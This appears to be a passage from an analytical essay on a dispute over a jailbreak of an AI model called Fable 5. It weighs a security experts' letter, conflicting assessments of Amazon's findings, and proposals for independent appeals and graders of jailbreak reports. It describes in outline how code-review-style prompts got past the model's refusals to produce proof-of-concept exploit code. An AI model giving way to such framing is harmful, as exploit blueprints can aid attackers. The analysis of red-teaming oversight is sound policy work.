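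"Secure code review" also doesn't fully describe what the jailbreak enabled. Stamos said the White House seemed alarmed that Fable 5 could write proofs of concept, and several people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios the same. Security teams use proofs of concept to understand a flaw and confirm that they have fixed it, but attackers can use them as a blueprint. The signatories could have defended this ability openly, but they called everything code review and left out the part that worried officials.

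### Signing without reading

In her post for Luta Security, Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report but were sure nothing in it could justify "kneecapping our defenses". She meant this as a sign of how strongly they felt.

That conviction may be right, but if people would have signed no matter what the researchers found, their signatures aren't evidence about the findings. For that, the public had Moussouris's word, Anthropic's brief statement, and whatever Stamos had learned from talking with technical staff involved in the dispute.

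The signatures are better evidence of how much the controls hinder security work. A head of security knows whether losing a model will slow the team's work without reading Amazon's report. The signatories could also judge from experience what other models do. So the letter deserves much more weight on the signatories' own work than on the report, which nearly all of them hadn't seen.

Some security researchers shared the letter's aim but criticised it anyway. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the export controls, but in flyingpenguin's *FreeFable Says the Mythos Monster They Sold You Is a Mouse* he accused several signatories of reversing themselves. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, had published a paper that called AI-driven offence "the new baseline" and urged companies to prepare for attacks by models like Mythos. Ottenheimer found that four people who worked on that paper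 then signed the June letter: Gadi Evron, Rich Mogull, Joshua Saxe and Moussouris. He thinks commercial interests explain the change, since describing a model as frightening helped to sell security products in April, but by June it was easier to free a model from export controls if it seemed unremarkable.

The two documents conflict less than Ottenheimer suggests. A person can consistently believe that AI has made attacks much more dangerous and that one jailbreak added nothing to the danger. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, so Mythos had stronger competition by June. But the signatories weakened this defence by writing that AI had been producing working exploits at superhuman levels "since last year". If that was true, it is hard to see why the April paper described Mythos as the start of a new era. Ottenheimer's account of people's motives is speculation, but he is right that some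 of the same experts described the threat very differently when they wanted a different response.

Zack Korman, who co-founded the AI security company Embroidery, said the letter's statements "contradict each other". Its claim that the government took "the best models" from defenders is certainly in tension with its claim that those models aren't uniquely good. The signatories could answer that even a small advantage matters to people who fix bugs all day, but it would matter to attackers too. Korman also pointed out that most defenders couldn't use Mythos even before the order, because only members of Project Glasswing had access. His point is fair for Mythos 5 but not for Fable 5, which had been on public sale.

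The government lifted the controls 16 days after the letter appeared, but it is doubtful how much the letter contributed. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier. The Miami Herald reported that CAISI had first tested and approved the new safeguards, and quoted Lutnick as saying that officials had worked closely with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". The signatories got the models back, but through private negotiations rather than the open process they had asked for.

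### Whose assessment to trust

Most people will never see Amazon's report, so they have to decide whose account of it to believe. A trustworthy assessor has seen the evidence, has the skill to judge it, has no stake in the answer, and describes the work well enough for somebody else to repeat it. None of the main parties in June met all four conditions.

| Assessor | Evidence | Skill | Stake in the answer | Can others repeat the work? |
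|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moussouris | Read the report | Leading expert on vulnerability disclosure | Unpaid, but Anthropic chose her | No, because the report is private |
| Anthropic | Had the report, the model and its usage records | High | Its own product | Partly, because it named the models it compared but not its prompts |
| Amazon | Did the original tests | High | Invests in Anthropic and sells its models | No, because it hasn't published its methods |
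| US government | Had the findings and ran its own tests | High at the National Security Agency and CAISI | Already in conflict with Anthropic | No, because it hasn't published its results |

Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). This removes one reason for doubt, but a company that picks its own reviewer can pick someone whose views it already knows. Moussouris had spent years helping to renegotiate an international export control agreement because its wording threatened ordinary defensive work. That experience made her unusually well qualified to judge the order's side effects, but also likely to oppose the order before reading the report.

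Her description of the researchers' prompts is therefore more useful than her verdict on the government. Anthropic later confirmed the outline of what she described, but it also disclosed exploit code that she hadn't mentioned. Her post also didn't settle whether there had been a jailbreak. Mowshowitz concluded from it that there hadn't been one, while Kahn kept calling the technique a jailbreak after reading it.

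The administration attacked her instead of her analysis. Kahn relays an Axios report in which an unnamed source said officials regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and suggested that Anthropic's decision to involve her had made matters worse. Chris Krebs, a former official whom President Trump had fired, vouched for her analysis, which apparently didn't help. Her politics have no bearing on whether Fable 5 refused one prompt and answered another. If officials distrusted her, they could have shown the report to an expert of their choice and published that expert's conclusions. The administration did not reply to Lyons's request for a response to her claims before publication of *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* (Lyons, 2026).

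Officials did have their own technical review. The AI Daily Brief relays a Politico account of three calls on 12 June, in which Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and asked for more time and information. Cairncross and Bessent cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as "proof". The agency has the skill to judge such findings, but it was not a neutral reviewer if the Washington Post was right that it had been pushing for export controls before Fable 5 came out. It is also unclear whether the agency confirmed that the technique worked, which Anthropic largely accepted, or that it gave attackers something new, which Anthropic denied.

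Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes its test results more believable, but it has never said publicly how severe it thought the original finding was.

A joint review could have made up for these weaknesses. Anthropic and the government could each have chosen an expert, and the experts could have run Amazon's prompts on Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 over a weekend. If the experts agreed, neither side could easily have blamed the other's choice. Otherwise, the experts could at least have told the public which result they disagreed about.

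### Appeals and outside graders

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want something similar for everyday reports, an appeal to an independent expert. This would address critics' complaint on Hacker News that testers who sign the agreement for OpenAI's biology bounty have no recourse if OpenAI rejects their work.

Suppose a developer gives a jailbreak the lowest rating because two rival models provide the same help. The finder appeals without publishing the prompt, and the expert runs the same task 20 times on each model. The jailbroken model succeeds 18 times and the other two succeed once each, so the expert raises the rating. The developer must either accept the new rating or have its leaders approve an override, which it counts in its published statistics.

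Appeals wouldn't help everyone. Barton-Cooper had no decision from xAI to appeal, so the rules would have to treat a long silence as a rejection. An expert applying the developer's own rubric also can't do much if the developer excludes jailbreaks altogether, as Google and Meta do. And if companies ignore reports because they fear creating evidence for lawsuits, they will be even less willing to publish a list of the experts they overruled. A legal duty to answer reports might be the only solution to that problem.

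Choosing the expert is also difficult. If the developer chooses and pays, the expert has a reason to keep the developer happy. Few people have the necessary skills, and many of them already work for AI companies. FAR.AI, for example, would be an obvious candidate, but it would be judging its own clients. Developers and researchers could agree on a list of experts in advance and draw a name at random for each appeal.

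An outside grader would replace the developer's first rating with its own. It could apply one scale to every company, so that the same finding wouldn't be rated severe at one and trivial at another. It could also retest old jailbreaks each time a developer releases a new model. Retesting would quickly settle disputes like the one over Inception, where the developer has marked a problem as resolved and the finder says it still exists.

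The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, already has a panel of experts that grades AI developers' safety practices. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in summer 2026 the panel gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind a C+ for risk assessment, which indicates "little external input", and gave SpaceXAI a D-. Such grades may embarrass a company, but a finder can't use them to judge whether a particular jailbreak is serious.

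A grader might not have prevented the June order. It could probably have compared Fable 5 with other models within days, but officials could still have insisted on taking the model down in the meantime. They might also have rejected the result, as they rejected Moussouris's. A grader that both the government and the developers had accepted before the dispute would have been harder to dismiss, because neither side would have known which result would favor it.
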